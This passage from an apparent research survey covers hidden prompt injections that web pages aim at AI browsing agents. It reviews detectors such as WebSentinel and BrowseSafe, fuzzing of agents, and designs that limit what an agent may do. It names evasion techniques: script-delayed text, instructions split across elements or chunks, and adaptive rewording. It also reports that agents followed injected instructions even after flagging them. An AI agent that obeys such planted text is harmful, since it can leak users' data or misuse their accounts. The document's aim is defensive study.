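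Chen, Chen and Karray trace the method to studies of search-engine spam from about two decades ago. The earliest of these compared two of the crawler's own copies to allow for ordinary changes. Later researchers worked out which signals sites were using, including the User-Agent string, the network address and whether the visitor ran scripts. Changing one signal at a time works just as well for finding out how a site recognises agents.

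A crawler looking for text aimed at agents is harder to disguise than a phishing crawler, which needs a common browser and a home internet connection to pass for an ordinary person. It has to pass for a particular company's agent, but it cannot use that company's addresses or signatures. Changing the browser name is unlikely to help. Chen, Chen and Karray cite an earlier study of 270,000 pages that found no differences between browser names before scripts ran. They also mention a developer's test of 300 sites using signed and unsigned requests, which found a handful of Markdown versions and one hidden passage.

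Once a crawler has the right copy of a page, phishing is also easier to recognize than hidden instructions. A bank's login form on an unrelated domain is strong evidence of fraud, while text aimed at an agent may be a single sentence in an otherwise legitimate page.

### Recording how text arrived

Browsers can report changes to the DOM as they happen. Starting from the initial HTML, software could use these reports to label each passage as sent by the server, added by a script during loading, or appearing after a click. It could also keep text that a script deleted. On the library's page, CEDAR, ASPEN and ROWAN would each get a different label.

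The label alone is weak evidence of intent, because on a site built entirely by scripts, every sentence would get it. It is more useful combined with other evidence. A paragraph that a script adds off-screen several seconds after loading, without a click, fits the reviewerpress scam. But a site might add a short message such as "three new results" in the same way for people who use screen readers.

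This method also has gaps. The browser reports what changed but not which script changed it, so distinguishing the site's own code from a supplier's would take further monitoring. Recording also has to start before the page's first script runs. The record would not include words drawn on a canvas or the descriptions of WebMCP tools. An instruction that a server sends only to agents arrives in the initial HTML and gets the same label as the rest of the page.

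### WebSentinel: checking suspect parts in context

*WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that first extracts eight kinds of page content that attackers have used before: duplicated elements, forms, pop-ups, comments, GitLab issues, emails, chat messages and code that alters pixels. It finds most of them by searching for patterns in the page's code. Pop-ups vary so much that patterns alone found 1% of them, so the researchers used GPT-4o, which found all of them when given carefully written instructions.

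GPT-4o then checks each part against the rest of the page for signs such as a form that asks for information the page has already requested, or a pop-up unrelated to the page's purpose. If any part fails this check, WebSentinel flags the page and identifies that part.

The researchers tested it on 3,698 attacked pages and 1,252 clean ones. It classified 99.1% of them correctly, compared with 87.1% for the best alternative. Depending on the type of page, it missed at most 1.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of clean pages. Both the extracted parts and the rest of the page mattered for detection. GPT-4o missed 62.3% of one group of attacks when it received the whole page without the extracted parts, and 49.7% when it received only the parts.

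These results show how well WebSentinel finds the kinds of attack it was designed for. Its eight categories come from five published attacks, which also supplied the attacked pages in the test. No category covers a collapsed section, a tooltip or an ordinary paragraph. Ordinary paragraphs held 11,105 of the 38,675 injections that Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected for BrowseSafe++, more than any other location.

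WebSentinel treats a page as a single HTML file, so its results with hidden text depend on when someone saves that file. A copy saved before scripts run lacks any comment that a script loads later. WebSentinel searches for one function that scripts use to alter pixels, but a script can draw words on a canvas with a different one. WebSentinel also deletes scripts and style rules before GPT-4o reads the surrounding page. Without this step the input was 11 times as long, but the step also removes evidence of how the page hid or built its text.

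The researchers also let an automated attacker revise its text up to 20 times. WebSentinel's miss rate rose only from 0.7% to 2.0%. The attack's success rate fell from 64% to 6% because the wording that got past the detector was less effective on the agent.

### BrowseSafe and its successor

Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues trained BrowseSafe's detector on thousands of artificial pages made from the text of real websites. They added harmless comments, hidden form fields and text for screen readers to both the attacked and the clean pages, because a detector could otherwise learn to treat any hidden text as an attack. These additions made detection harder for the models they tested, whose average balanced accuracy fell from about 90% on pages with none to about 81% on pages with three.

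BrowseSafe's own detector caught 84.1% of attacks, and 97.8% of its alarms were correct. The 91% figure that The Decoder reported matches the detector's balanced accuracy, not the share of attacks it caught.

The training data have no category for script-built text, collapsed sections or panels that load on a click. Their hidden instructions are in comments, attributes, form fields and text that styling hides. This could matter, because the detector's F1 score fell from 0.905 to 0.788 when the researchers tested it on locations they had left out of the training data. Unfamiliar kinds of attack lowered the score only to 0.863, and unfamiliar websites did not lower it at all. But a script-built paragraph looks like any other paragraph once it is in the DOM, so it may not count as an unfamiliar location.

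Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained two much smaller detectors for BrowseSafe++ on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection. The text detector reached an F1 score of 0.983 on HTML and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model in the test, wrongly flagged about 14%. BrowseSafe++ has the same gap in locations.

Even a 1.35% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million, while the detector would raise about 13,500 false alarms per million pages. Agents may visit riskier pages than a random sample of the web, and the archive search missed some injections, but false alarms would probably still far outnumber real ones.

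The researchers also placed the text detector in front of an agent that used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with injections in their original wording. Against an attacker who could make up to 64 attempts, it lowered the attack success rate only from 93.6% to 84.2%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed on clean pages from 97.9% to 91.2%.

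Anthropic pairs its Claude for Chrome extension with classifiers that scan for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive parts of a page's interface. If the classifiers identify an attack, Anthropic's software adjusts Claude's behaviour.

### Testing the agent instead of the page

Developers can also find out in advance which hidden instructions their agent obeys. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) describes a fuzzer, a program that generates many test inputs to find failures. This fuzzer starts with 248 page templates and has a language model write variations. It opens each page in a new browser tab and has the agent process it. Every page contains a planted link or button that the agent has no reason to click. If the agent clicks it, the fuzzer records a success and uses the result to write the next page.

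The pages run in a real browser, so the fuzzer can test instructions that scripts assemble. In one of Cohen's examples, a script waits half a second after the page opens so that its text appears after the agent's first scan.

The paper's figures are weak evidence about real products. Its abstract states that AI browsers failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth round, but the body presents those numbers as a projection. For the demonstration, three language models wrote 100 pages each, and Cohen built a simplified assistant to read them. The assistant clicked the planted element on 5, 8 and 15 pages in the three sets, and the paper calls even these figures illustrative. Cohen also ensured that the assistant received all the hidden text, whereas a real agent's page representation might leave some of it out.

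Developers could still use the method to run the missing experiment on instructions that appear only after a click or a hover, because they can measure success by counting an agent's clicks on the planted link. Cohen acknowledges that this count would miss an instruction that only changes a summary.

### Checking what the model actually reads

A detector protects an agent only if it examines the text that reaches the agent's model. If the detector requests its own copy of the page, the site may send it a different one. This also happens without any deception when a page requires a login. A detector that opens a webmail address without the user's login gets a sign-in form, while the agent gets the inbox.

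Scripts can also add text after a scan, so the detector should check every capture that the model receives, as in the WebAgentGuard design. BrowseSafe saves time by checking a page while the agent's model plans its next step, and the agent waits for the result before continuing.

A page's format affects detection even when its wording stays the same. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues converted pages to Markdown, the share of attacks detected fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for three kinds of attack, although every injection remained intact. The change from text to screenshots was larger still for GPT-5.4 nano, whose F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.38. The model GPT-OSS caught 73.7% of attacks in its best text format, but 87.7% when an alarm in any of three formats counted. Checking several formats would also combine their false alarms.

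Converting a page can also reveal an instruction that was not obvious before. An attacker might split a sentence across several HTML elements, and a program that strips the tags would join the pieces. A detector that reads only the HTML could miss the sentence, while the model receives it whole. If a tool instead gives the model a summary of the page, an injected instruction could already have influenced that summary, so Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues have BrowseSafe scan the original content. Scanning both the original page and the version the model receives would cover both cases.

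BrowseSafe divides long pages into separate chunks and blocks the whole page if it flags any chunk. An instruction could therefore get through if its parts fall in different chunks and each looks harmless on its own. The BrowseSafe++ text detector uses overlapping chunks, which helps when an instruction crosses a boundary but not when its parts are far apart.

Asking the agent's own model to watch for attacks is a poor substitute for a separate check that can block the page. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, the same model had correctly flagged the page when classifying it.

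### Limiting what the agent can do

Vardanyan points out that detection usually makes attacks less likely to succeed without ruling out any type of attack, and that even rare failures are unacceptable for an agent with access to email or a bank account. Other defences therefore restrict what an agent can do after it reads an untrusted page, whether or not anyone has found an instruction there. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues mention three such designs. CaMeL puts a protective layer around the model that should work even if an attacker controls the model, FIDES controls where information can flow, and Progent gives developers a language for writing rules about an agent's privileges. For example, a rule could let the traveller's agent read any hotel's page but send a passport number only to the site where the traveller has chosen to book. The rule would apply whether an instruction came from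 a script, a closed panel or a page meant only for agents. But it could block an honest booking that the developer had not foreseen, and it would not stop a false claim on a page from changing which hotel the agent recommends.
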